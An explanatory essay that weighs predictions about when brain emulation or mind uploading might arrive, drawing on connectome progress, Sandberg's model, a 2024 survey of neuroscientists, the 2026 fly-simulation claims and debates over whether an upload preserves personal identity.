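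An emulation has to reproduce the internal processes that cause a brain's behavior, as well as the behavior itself. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it was missing.

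To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its structure, which they can make only after death. They fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, such as breaking one neuron into pieces or fusing two into one. The finished map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect and how many synapses (contact points) join them, but very little about the molecules that set the strength of each synapse.

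Researchers also need recordings of a living brain at work. Electrodes can record every spike, the brief electrical pulse a neuron fires, but from a few thousand cells at most. Alternatively, they can give neurons a gene for a protein that glows when the cell is active, and film them through a microscope. This method can follow about a million mouse neurons at once, though the glow changes too slowly to show every spike.

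A modeller then turns each neuron into equations. One of the simplest is the *leaky integrate-and-fire* neuron, whose voltage *V* follows the rule

τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + *RI*

Here *I* is the current arriving from other neurons, *R* is the cell's resistance, *V*₀ is its resting voltage, and τ sets how fast the charge leaks away. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, *V* drops back, and each neuron downstream receives a pulse whose size depends on the synapse. Even this crude model needs a threshold and a leak rate for every neuron, and a strength and a delay for every synapse. Researchers can get some of these values from the connectome but need recordings for the rest. An emulation that learns also needs rules for how its synapses change with experience, and a body, real or simulated, that provides sensory input and carries out its commands.

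Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. Equations like this one might be enough for most neurons, or a faithful model might have to track hormones, supporting cells and individual types of protein.

### The long-delay predictions

In October 2015 Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University who builds models of brain circuits, asked in the *New York Times* whether people would ever upload their brains. He saw no reason in principle why it could not happen "in the very far future" (quoted in SelfAwarePatterns, *The feasibility of mind uploading*, 2015), but he had doubts about the amount of detail involved.

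The best map at the time covered a speck of brain tissue with 1,700 synapses, and a human brain has more than a hundred billion times as many. Freethought Blogs' *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015) quotes Miller's estimate of the time needed to map a whole brain: "My wild guess: centuries." Miller thought that mapping would be only a first step, because the strength of a synapse can change within thousandths of a second and changes more permanently as a person learns. He wrote that giving each synapse one fixed strength would be like describing air traffic by the average number of flights between each pair of airports.

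Miller's other figure, "thousands or even millions of years", is vaguer than it looks out of context. He doubted that anyone would soon be able to preserve a brain after death well enough for a civilisation "perhaps" that far in the future to recreate the mind. He was imagining how long a preserved brain might have to wait, and offered no calculation.

Gary Marcus replied with a comparison to flying machines and said there was a very good chance of brain uploads "within a century or two at most". The biologist PZ Myers, who wrote the Freethought Blogs post, sided with Miller but for a different reason. He argued that copying a particular person would require capturing the position and state of every molecule in the brain at one instant, which conflicts with physical limits. That is close to a prediction that uploading is impossible, but it holds only if every molecule matters. Surgeons sometimes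 cool patients so deeply that electrical activity in the brain stops, and the patients still have their long-term memories when they wake. Those memories therefore can't be stored in the exact motion of every charged particle.

The Brain Preservation Foundation, which promotes research into preserving brains for possible revival, answered Miller two weeks after his article with *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think* (2015). The foundation argued that the brain is noisy and highly redundant, so it probably doesn't depend on single molecules, and that if molecules do matter, chemical fixation can lock them in place within minutes. It also pointed out that some research groups already modelled synapses in far more detail than one fixed strength, and it saw no reason why future models could not include hormones and learning.

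The point about noise is good, but the last point rebuts a claim Miller hadn't made. He already agreed that emulation was possible and was asking how long it would take. On timing, the foundation relied on the exponential growth of computing and new money for neuroscience. Its president, Kenneth Hayworth, compared emulation to a Moon landing, a project that would need large resources over decades. But according to Scientific American's *Can Our Minds Live Forever?*, he also admitted that a future of uploaded people is "probably centuries away". He and Miller therefore disagreed less than their exchange suggests.

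Dobromir Rahnev, a psychologist who studies perception, answered the question for a fifteen-year-old reader in Georgia Tech's *Can You Upload a Human Mind Into a Computer?* (2025). He fully expects mind uploading to happen eventually, but "would be shocked" if it happened within 100 years and thinks it might in 200. He is more hopeful than Miller about mapping the brain, which he thinks may be possible in a few decades. His main worry is simulating the brain once it is mapped, because each neuron constantly adjusts how it works and nobody knows how groups of neurons produce thoughts. The simulated senses would also have to be extremely accurate, because people who lose their normal sensations often suffer badly. As a possible shortcut, Rahnev suggests working out what the brain computes and simulating only the essential parts, but he says scientists are very far from knowing what it computes.

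### Two promises that have come due

In July 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, told a conference audience that he and his colleagues could build a human brain within ten years. His Blue Brain Project was simulating a small piece of rat cortex. In 2013 the European Union backed a much larger Human Brain Project under his leadership. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested in an open letter the next year, and Markram soon lost control of the project. The Brain Preservation Foundation cited the project in 2015 as a reason for optimism. It ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. It had produced brain atlases and shared computing tools, but no simulated human brain.

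In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a simulation with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, it took 14,000 graphics processors and ran at 1/120th of normal speed. By neuron count alone, Markram's prediction might be considered only five years late. But the researchers had to guess the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show a single neuron, and they gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the synapses it should have had, so the model could not behave like any particular person's brain.

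The programmer Jeff Kaufman made a much more modest forecast in 2011. He expected someone to have emulated the roundworm *C. elegans* by about 2021. The millimetre-long worm has only about 300 neurons, and biologists had published its wiring in 1986. Two projects, Nemaload and OpenWorm, were starting when he made the forecast. Nemaload stopped in 2013. OpenWorm has a simulated worm that crawls, but its nerves send signals to the body without getting any back. In 2024 a different team's model, BAAIWorm, combined simple sensing with a realistic zigzag crawl. Neither model is an emulation, because a real worm also learns which smells mean food, seeks out a preferred temperature and sleeps.

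Kaufman's forecast failed because the wiring alone turned out to provide too little information. In 2023 researchers used light to activate neurons one at a time in the worm's head while filming the others, testing 23,433 pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals often travelled differently from the wiring map's predictions, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't touch. Recording from the worm is also hard because its head swings nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls. The best recordings cover about half of its neurons for a few minutes. Computing power was never the obstacle, since a chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons.

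### Sandberg's model of arrival dates

Most forecasts of human emulation are a single person's hunch. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to make the guesses explicit. An emulation arrives in the model when the last of its ingredients does:

*T* = max(*T*(hardware), *T*(scanning), *T*(neuroscience))

The model draws each date at random from a range. Hardware is ready when a project with between $1 million and $1 billion can afford enough computing, and the amount needed depends on how much detail a brain emulation needs. Serious work on scanning starts within thirty years and takes about ten years more. The time needed to turn scans into a working brain model varies much more, and Sandberg considered it the hardest part to estimate.

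In 20 per cent of the model's 100,000 runs, computers never became good enough for emulation. In the rest, the median arrival date was 2064, half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and 2.4 per cent came before 2040. Across all runs, the model gives a 40 per cent chance of emulation by 2064 and 60 per cent by 2080.

When Sandberg used a different set of historical computer prices, the share of runs that never succeeded rose from 20 to 51 per cent. The median date among the successful runs was 2059, almost unchanged, but the overall chance of emulation by then was about 25 per cent. Sandberg also assumed that scientists can turn a scan into a working brain, which Miller doubted they could do for a very long time. Sandberg described the result as mostly a combination of his own guesses, to be taken "with a great deal of salt".

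Hardware was the last ingredient to arrive in 56 per cent of the runs of Sandberg's model. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the longer report, argues that the main barrier is now experimental data. If that is right, the arrival date depends mostly on the part of the model that Sandberg was least able to estimate.

### What 312 neuroscientists expected

For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed two groups of neuroscientists by email between August and October 2024. Thirty-three specialists in how the brain stores memories replied (12.1 per cent of those reached), as did 279 neuroscientists who had contributed to a computational neuroscience conference (7.3 per cent). About three-quarters of the 312 finished the questionnaire.

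Just over 70 per cent of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strength of synapses. Respondents agreed much less about whether anyone could read a memory from such a structure. Forty-six per cent said that a static snapshot of a brain, down to its molecules, would in theory reveal at least one specific memory, and 32 per cent said it would not.

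Respondents then considered an animal's brain preserved by an existing method, chemical fixation followed by deep cooling. They estimated the probability that someone could in theory use the brain, along with recordings from other animals of the same species, to build an emulation with the animal's long-term memories. The median answer was 40 per cent, rising to 62 per cent if researchers had also recorded that brain's activity while the animal was alive. A related question, about recovering at least some memories from a preserved brain, had a median of 41 per cent, but the answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent.

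Respondents to the survey also estimated when the first worm, mouse and human brains would be emulated. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain whose behaviour nobody could tell apart from the original's. The table gives the median year for each level of confidence.

| Animal | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
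| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median date for a human emulation is approximate because respondents had to choose from a list of years, which ended with 2095, 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". Anyone who, like Miller, expected it to take thousands of years had no suitable answer. Few respondents seem to have been that pessimistic, since only about one in ten put the chance of a human emulation ever existing below 10 per cent. Rahnev, who would be shocked to see one before 2125, is somewhat more pessimistic than the median.

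The answers are somewhat inconsistent. The median respondent was 90 per cent confident of a human emulation by 2200, but only 62 per cent confident that a full structural map plus detailed recordings would be enough to build one that remembers. Future researchers might have other kinds of data, which could explain the difference, but respondents may also have given the dates less thought. Rewording a question about dates moved AI researchers' predictions by decades, and nobody has tried a similar check on these neuroscientists.

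Low response rates can distort a survey, but the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to reply. The team has an interest in the subject, since Kendziorra runs a company that preserves people after death, McKenzie works for a brain preservation organisation, and a group that funds such research paid for the survey. The specialists in memory storage were less hopeful about recovering memories than the other respondents (a median of 30 per cent against 50), but there were so few specialists that the gap could be due to chance.

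### Wiring maps

Connectomics, the mapping of neural wiring, has advanced faster than any other part of the work. In October 2024 a consortium published the complete connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Correcting it took 33 person-years, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map so far, which covers a male fly's whole central nervous system. It has about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). The male map also includes the nerve cord, which carries commands from the brain to the muscles, as a spinal cord does.

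Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. The largest is a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, which software detected and people have only partly checked. A similar-sized piece of human cortex has about 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully checked 104.

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals. To map a whole brain for about $1 billion, it would have to fall to around $10 for a mouse, which has 70 million neurons, and one cent for a human. Mouse neurons are large and branching, and correcting the map of one can take 40 hours. At that rate, correcting the map of a whole mouse brain would take 2.8 billion hours, or about 1.4 million working years.

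In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a program that Schons says reduces that human labour about eightyfold. A mouse brain would still take some 17,500 working years. Other groups are expanding brain tissue to twenty times its normal size so that ordinary light microscopes can image it, and labelling each neuron with its own combination of colours.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take up to 17 years and that corrections alone could cost $7–21 billion. Schons, who found the idea of brain emulation absurd at the time, now sees a way to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. This estimate, made three years later, assumes that several new methods will work together on a whole brain, which nobody has shown yet.

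### Missing recordings

Researchers can spend years imaging a dead brain under microscopes, but they have to record a living brain's activity as it happens. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with enough detail to follow each cell. The nearest attempts cover about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's nervous system. These recordings usually last minutes or hours and are too slow to catch every spike.

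The gap is much wider for mammals. If 200 measurements a second are enough to follow a neuron, a mouse brain requires 14 billion a second. That is 700 times as many as the best optical recordings make, which is about 20 million, or a million cells measured twenty times a second. A human brain would require 860,000 times as many as the best recordings make. Light also can't reach most of a living mammal's brain, which limits optical recording.

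Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect whole-brain recordings of mammals in the foreseeable future. They suggest recording and mapping the brains of the same individual small animals to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour. Researchers could then apply those rules to mammal brains that they can map but not fully record. Schons calls this last step speculative. One project has recorded about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and then photographed the same fish's brain, at a cost of more than $10 million.

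### The fruit fly simulation of March 2026

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, head of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, announced that his company had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating, while a display beside it showed flickering neurons. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy", but didn't explain how that figure was measured.

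Two days later, Eon Systems described the method in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had connected a published model of the fly's brain to a published model of its body. The brain model has about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, with wiring from the female connectome. Sugar or dust in the virtual world activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds. Software reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the brain and translates their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Separate programs, already trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The fly's new position changes what it senses, and the cycle repeats.

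The company admitted that it had set some of the links between brain and body by hand, and that the visual activity in the video was "somewhat 'decorative'". It also wrote that the result was not proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does. This account was fair, but it contradicted the announcement.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the body model produced most of what viewers saw. The model could already walk and groom, so a three-line script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could have replaced the brain and produced much the same video. A real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to turn commands into leg movements, and Eon's model had none of them.

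Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues made a similar point by connecting a model of the worm's 300 neurons to a virtual fly's body and training the links between them until the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that they called it a digital sphinx, after the mythical creature with mismatched parts. Because a model of a worm's brain can be trained to drive a fly's legs, lifelike walking is no evidence that a brain model is right. The experiment isn't an exact test of Eon's fly, because Eon chose some of its links by hand. But Eon's fly also relied on a program that had learned to walk.

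Some of the company's own people were uneasy. Hayworth, who advised it, said his most important advice had been not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Philip Shiu, its head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the fly was not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin. (Shiu is also one of the five contributors to the 2025 report.)

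The brain model that Eon used, which Shiu and his colleagues published in 2024, is more impressive than the video. They gave every neuron the same properties, took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, and adjusted one overall constant by trial and error. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, much as in real flies. Wiring evidently carries a lot of information about simple reflexes, though it doesn't carry everything. In the fly's visual system, models built from the connectome mostly predict whether a cell prefers light or dark spots, but The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that they don't always match real recordings.

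After the release of the male fly connectome, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most didn't show a full loop from sensing to movement. In one game demonstration, the fly had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw.

### Which predictions can be scored

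The table lists the forecasts in the order in which they fall due.

| Forecast | Made by | Due | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated human brain | Markram, 2009 | 2019 | Failed |
| Emulated worm | Kaufman, 2011 | about 2021 | Failed |
| Reliable human brain preservation, and tested models of memory storage in simple animals | Brain Preservation Foundation, 2015 | about 2025 | Partly met at best |
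| Accurate emulation of a fly or young fish | Schons, 2026 | 2029–2034 | Open |
| Emulated worm, even odds | Median neuroscientist, 2024 | 2045 | Open |
| Generic human brain emulation | Schons, 2026 | late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Open |
| Human emulation, if it ever comes | Sandberg, 2014 | 2064 (median) | Open |
| No mind uploading before this date | Rahnev, 2025 | 2125 | Open |
| Human connectome | Miller, 2015 | "centuries" | Open |

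The foundation's forecast was about half right. Its favoured method preserves the fine structure of animal brains well, and in 2018 the foundation awarded a prize for a pig's brain preserved that way. But confirming that the method preserves a person's memories requires knowing exactly what stores them, and the 2024 survey found no agreement on that.

Schons's dates are the earliest that have not yet passed, but they need to be read with care. He expects a convincing emulation of a fly or fish years before the median neuroscientist expects one of a worm. Worms are awkward to record from, which makes this order less odd, but his view is still far from his colleagues'. His human emulation would also combine data from many people, so it would not have any individual's memories and would not count as an emulation by the survey's definition.

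Miller's guess about the connectome can't be proved wrong until somebody maps a human brain. But the largest map of mammal brain tissue grew from 1,700 synapses to 523 million in ten years, a factor of about 300,000. A human brain has at least 300,000 times as many synapses as the larger map. Miller also wrote in 2015 that nobody had a realistic estimate of how long mapping a whole brain would take. That was out of date within eight years, when the Wellcome Trust published an estimate for the mouse brain.

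The evidence on Miller's objection to fixed synapse strengths is mixed. The 2024 fly model gives every connection one unchanging strength, the simplification Miller compared to averaging air traffic, and it still predicts feeding and grooming. But Miller's main concern was a mind that learns and remembers, and Andregg acknowledged that Eon's fly can't form long-term memories.

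## Where the comparison with flight and spaceflight holds for uploading, and where it fails

In his 2015 reply to Kenneth Miller, Gary Marcus accepted Miller's account of how complicated a synapse is but objected that Miller had ignored the pace of technology. Marcus argued that what matters is the ratio between complexity and progress. His examples, reprinted by Freethought Blogs, were that two hundred years earlier people thought flying machines more or less impossible, could not have conceived of a mobile phone, and did not know what a genome was, let alone that a laboratory might read one for a thousand dollars. He thought uploads would probably arrive within a century or two and saw "no real argument to the contrary."

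In *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, Marcus (2015) complained that hype about artificial intelligence had run far ahead of reality, though he saw no limit in principle, since "carbon isn't magical".

PZ Myers replied that better technology for counting parts solves only half the problem. Laboratories can read the letters of a genome, but reading more of them won't explain how they produce a working cell. Myers agreed that people might one day build something as complicated as a brain, since parents already do so by having children, but he argued that uploading requires a copy of one particular brain. Two people's brains have about the same number of parts in roughly the same arrangement, so a working brain built to that general plan would not preserve a specific person.

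### The argument from past failures

Marcus made his case in a few sentences. Written out in full, the argument that enthusiasts draw from such examples has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts have often called a technology impossible or centuries away, and events soon proved them wrong.
2. Some neuroscientists now say that mind uploading is centuries away.
3. Uploading resembles those earlier technologies in whatever made the experts wrong.
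4. Therefore the neuroscientists are probably wrong, and uploading will arrive much sooner than they expect.

The first premise is true if "often" means that there are many examples, but that doesn't show what share of such judgements fail. Nobody has measured that share, and Newcomb was already warning against the inference in 1901. "Soon" is also misleading. By 1815, two hundred years before Marcus wrote, the English engineer George Cayley had already published the basic principles of the aeroplane, and the Wrights flew 88 years later. Someone who told Cayley that it would take about a century would have been nearly right. The Wrights proved Newcomb wrong in a little over two years because he spoke near the end of a long development. To use the comparison, one would have to know whether Miller was speaking at a similarly late stage in neuroscience or at an early one, like Cayley's in flight.

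The second premise is true, but it gives the argument little to refute. Miller's "centuries" was a wild guess at how long it would take to map a human brain's wiring, and uploading would require more work after that. Marcus's "century or two" overlaps with Miller's estimate.

The conclusion is also too strong. If neuroscientists are bad at predicting when distant inventions will arrive, they could be wrong in either direction. Specialists in fusion power, for example, expected it too soon. A bad record would justify a wider range of dates for uploading, including some much earlier than Miller's, but it would not justify treating an early date as the most likely. That would require showing that uploading resembles the technologies that arrived earlier than experts predicted.

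### What uploading has in common with them

No known law of nature forbids emulation, as Miller and most of the other sceptics accept. Myers did appeal to physical limits on how precisely anyone can manipulate individual molecules. But a computer model only requires measuring enough molecules, not putting them in place. His argument therefore doesn't rule out every design for emulation, whereas the conservation of energy does rule out every perpetual motion machine.

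Brains show that ordinary matter can think and remember, but they are weaker evidence for uploading than birds were for flight. Birds already did what aeroplanes were meant to do, whereas a brain doesn't show that a computer can run a copy of it or that anyone can recover a mind from preserved tissue. An emulated animal that still remembered something it had learned in life would show that uploading is possible, but nobody has made one. That is hardly decisive, because people reached the Moon without a natural example of spaceflight.

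The field also has its own failed dismissal. In *Scientific American* in 1979, Francis Crick, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, wrote that it was no use asking for the impossible, such as the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue together with the firing of all its neurons. In 2025, 46 years later, a consortium published something close to this for a mouse, with recordings from about 75,000 of the neurons. A strict judge could still defend Crick's claim, since people have checked only part of the map and the recordings miss many of the cells.

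Mapping neurons has also become much cheaper, though more slowly than genome sequencing, Marcus's best example. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,500 by the end of 2015, so the price halved roughly every eleven months. The cost of mapping a neuron has halved only every 5.3 years since 1986. A chart in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* shows it falling from about $100 towards $1 by 2030, which would require it to start falling slightly faster than the genome's price did.

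### One brain, at an unknown level of detail

Nobody can specify what a brain emulation requires as clearly as engineers could for a Moon flight or geneticists could for sequencing a genome. The engineers knew the speed they had to reach and could work out the fuel from the rocket equation, and the geneticists knew before they began sequencing that a genome is written in four letters. Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle which biological details matter for an emulation. Their candidates include ion concentrations, direct electrical contacts between neurons and the drift of signalling molecules. Even the worm C. elegans, with its 302 neurons, has at least 461 pairings of a signalling molecule with a receptor, none of which appears on a wiring diagram.

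The size of the project depends on how much detail the emulation includes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes between 0.3 million and 4 million operations a second, depending on whether the modeller treats the cell as a single point or divides it into five compartments. Modelling individual proteins would take far more. A mistake about the detail needed would also be harder to correct than a mistake in rocketry. If a rocket falls short, engineers can build another with more fuel. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that later finds it needed to record another type of molecule can't scan the same brain again.

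The strongest objection to the comparison with flight is Myers's point that uploading has to copy a particular individual. A reader of Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias observed that nobody built flying machines by imitating birds and butterflies, and doubted that anyone would build machine intelligence by imitating a brain cell by cell. Most of the experts who wrongly dismissed a technology assumed a design that inventors later abandoned. People working on uploading can change the microscope, the software and the computer, but they still have to reproduce a particular person's mind. The aeroplane is therefore a better precedent for artificial intelligence, which can use any design that works.

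Cloning is a closer precedent, since Dolly was a copy of a particular ewe. But a cell already packs its genes into a nucleus small enough to move with a pipette, and the egg then grew into a lamb through normal biological development. No natural process collects what a brain has learned and transfers it somewhere else.

People disagree about how exact the copy must be. One of Myers's readers suggested that it need only be as close to you as the person who woke up this morning is to the one who went to sleep. Myers answered that a scan's errors would be scattered at random, unlike a night's changes, and might leave you like someone who had just had a nearly fatal electric shock, fallen off a building and been hit on the head with a hammer. Another reader argued from mathematics that small disturbances die away in some complex systems but grow in others until the system behaves quite differently.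 He saw no reason to assume that the brain is the first kind.

People recover from concussion, general anaesthesia and epileptic seizures with their memories largely intact, so a brain's behaviour can survive a good deal of disturbance. But these disturbances are temporary, and the brain's cells still follow the right rules. An emulation might also have slightly wrong rules for how its synapses change. Those errors could accumulate for as long as it ran, so an emulation that began as a convincing copy of a person might become someone else within months.

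Engineers may not need to fully understand the brain to copy it. A 2015 essay published by Edge noted that people used vaccines centuries before anyone knew about the cells that make them work, and suggested that making a molecularly adequate copy of a brain might be easier than explaining one. But the essay was describing a copy made of biological material, which would run by itself. It acknowledged that translating the brain into silicon takes much deeper understanding, because a program does only what somebody has written into it.

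### Extrapolating from the worm and the fly

The easiest part of the job to put a date on is the wiring map. In 1986 the largest complete connectome was the worm's, with 302 neurons, and in 2024 it was a female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255. That is an increase of 461 times, or 8.85 doublings in 38 years, which makes one doubling every 4.3 years. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 618,000 times as many as the fly's, so it is another 19.2 doublings away:

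2024 + 4.3 × log₂(86,000,000,000 / 139,255) ≈ 2107

A curve of this kind always fits two points exactly, so the fit doesn't show how far off the calculated date could be. Equally reasonable choices of data lead to very different dates.

| What is extrapolated | Time to double (or halve) | Human brain mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, worm (1986) to female fly's brain (2024) | 4.3 years | 2107 |
| Neurons, worm (1986) to male fly's brain and nerve cord (2026) | 4.4 years | 2109 |
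| Neurons, worm (1986) to fly larva (2023) | 11.1 years | 2299 |
| Neurons, half a fly's brain (2020) to a whole one (2024) | 1.6 years | 2055 |
| Neurons, female fly (2024) to male fly (2026) | 7.7 years | 2172 |
| Synapses, worm (1986) to female fly (2024) | 2.9 years | 2086 |
| Synapses in a piece of mouse cortex (2015 to 2025) | 7 months | 2035 |
| Cost per neuron, until it reaches one cent | 5.3 years | 2095 |

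*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025) gives the male fly's neuron count as 166,691, and Google Research gives 25,000 for the half-brain of 2020. A fly larva has 3,016. Extrapolating in 2023 from complete brains alone would have given a date of 2299, and a year later the same calculation would have given a date almost two centuries earlier. When Miller wrote in 2015, the worm had held the record for 29 years, so there was no growth to extrapolate, and "centuries" was a fair reading of the evidence.

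The 2035 date rests on the most impressive progress, but it is the least believable because of the amount of microscopy required. Schons reports that the Wellcome Trust's plan for a mouse brain needed twenty electron microscopes running for about five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain has about 3,000 times the volume, so imaging one with the same machines would take 300,000 microscope-years, or ten thousand microscopes running for thirty years. The uncompressed images would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives. The trend can continue only if new methods keep replacing old ones, as they have so far.

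The record for the most neurons mapped also grows in jumps, because researchers map whole animals and study few with brains between a fly's and a mouse's in size. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* notes that the worm and fly maps each took more than ten years. If the record keeps doubling every 4.3 years, a map of a mouse's 70 million neurons would be finished in about 2063. If the mouse map is instead finished by 2040, as the Wellcome Trust estimates, the same calculation from worm to mouse would put the human map at about 2071. Mapping a mouse will therefore test the trend much better than mapping another fly.

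None of these dates is for an emulation. In a passage reprinted in Fight Aging!'s *Neuroscientists Are Also Capable of Incoherent Arguments Against Cryonics*, Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist who studies the worm *C. elegans*, wrote that if anyone could upload or even roughly simulate a brain, it should be this worm's. Biologists know all its genes, its thousand or so cells and every connection between its neurons. That map is now forty years old, but nobody has emulated the worm. If emulating a human brain also took forty years after mapping it, the 2107 date would become 2147. The gap might be shorter, because much of the delay with the worm came from a lack of tools for recording and stimulating neurons, and those tools now exist. It might also be longer, because nobody can record a whole human brain in action, as researchers hope to do with a worm's.

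### Recognising success

It was clear what would count as landing on the Moon. Observatories outside the United States followed Apollo 11's signals, and the crew brought back rocks. Zanichelli and colleagues note that brain emulation has no standard criteria for success, which makes claims like those about Eon's fly hard to settle. Nine months after those claims, Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) was still repeating Eon's unexplained figure of 91 per cent accuracy. It called the fly the first animal with a working digital brain, while stressing that the fly can't remember anything.

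Behaviour is the easiest thing to test. Christof Koch and Michael Buice of the Allen Institute proposed an "imitation game" for simulated brain tissue, which the Brain Preservation Foundation described in its reply to Miller. Experimenters run the same experiment on the model and on living cells, and the model passes if its results match those from the cells as closely as the experimenters need.

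Researchers could also test memory, with some effort. They could train a mouse to run a maze, preserve and scan its brain, and see whether the emulation takes the right route. With a person, they could ask about events that friends remember but no document records. They would need many questions, because an emulation that had lost one memory in twenty would have a 60 per cent chance of getting all ten right on a ten-question test, but less than a 1 per cent chance of getting all hundred right on a hundred-question test.

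Consciousness has no agreed test. In Nautilus' *Would you have any cosmetic neurology done*, the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that if an AI can seem conscious without being so, an upload might too, and the person who chose it would have given up consciousness without anyone noticing. The usual reply is that an emulation reproduces the internal causes of what a person says, including whatever made the original say "I am conscious". This is a good reason to take an emulation's claim to be conscious more seriously than a chatbot's, but it settles the matter only for people who already think that consciousness depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of.

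A conscious emulation with every memory intact would not settle whether the original person had survived. Those who think the person would survive argue that people remain themselves even though their bodies replace most of their material over the years, so survival must depend on the continuing pattern of memory and character. They also imagine a surgeon replacing neurons one at a time with electronic parts that do the same job. The patient does not seem to die at any step, and by the end the whole brain is artificial. The philosopher David Chalmers, who has defended this kind of gradual uploading, told Scientific American for *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?* that such questions would become practical "sometime in the next century or so".

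Opponents point to duplication. If a scan left the original brain unharmed, the person would still be in the laboratory while an emulation on a computer claimed to be that person, and nobody would say that the person had moved. Killing the original during the scan doesn't obviously change what the emulation is. A technician could also start two emulations from one scan. They can't both be the same person as the original, because they aren't the same person as each other. Some philosophers, notably Derek Parfit, accepted this and concluded that identity isn't what matters, and that having a successor with your memories and character is about as good as ordinary survival.

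No experiment can decide between these views, because they predict the same observations. Whichever view is true, the emulation will remember going to sleep before the scan and waking up afterwards. One of Myers's readers pointed out that outsiders could tell copy from original by checking which room each came from, but knowing which is the copy doesn't settle the disagreement. In a 2016 exchange on Econlib about *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book on a society of emulations, Bryan Caplan accepted for the sake of argument that the technology works, but still objected that Hanson had tacitly assumed emulations are "just as human as you or me".

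A working emulation would refute Miller if it came soon enough, but it would not refute someone who says mind uploading is impossible because the upload would only be a copy of the person. That claim is not a prediction about engineering, so the record of failed feasibility judgements has no bearing on it.

The Brain Preservation Foundation treats survival as a matter of degree. It asks how much of yourself you would need to keep for preservation to be worth choosing. You might keep your memories but lose your particular way of learning, or lose only a tenth of what distinguishes you from an identical twin. How much survives is probably the more useful question for engineers, who will produce imperfect copies long before good ones. But if survival is a matter of degree, people could disagree for decades about whether uploading has arrived.

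### Whether anyone would pay

Apollo cost roughly $250 billion in today's money over little more than a decade and employed about 400,000 people at its peak. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, or at most 5,000 including neighbouring fields. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience, only part of which went to emulation, at about $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades, about a fortieth of Apollo's annual spending.

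The need for funding can support either side of the comparison. Kenneth Hayworth's comparison with a Moon shot implies that progress would speed up greatly if a government decided to pay, and Woolley was wrong about spaceflight because governments did pay. But while an insect-sized emulation would cost only a few hundred million dollars, a human one might cost more than Apollo. Based on the Wellcome Trust's figure of $200–300 million for a mouse brain, imaging a human brain, with 3,000 times as much tissue, would cost $600–900 billion. Correcting the map and building a model from it would add to that.

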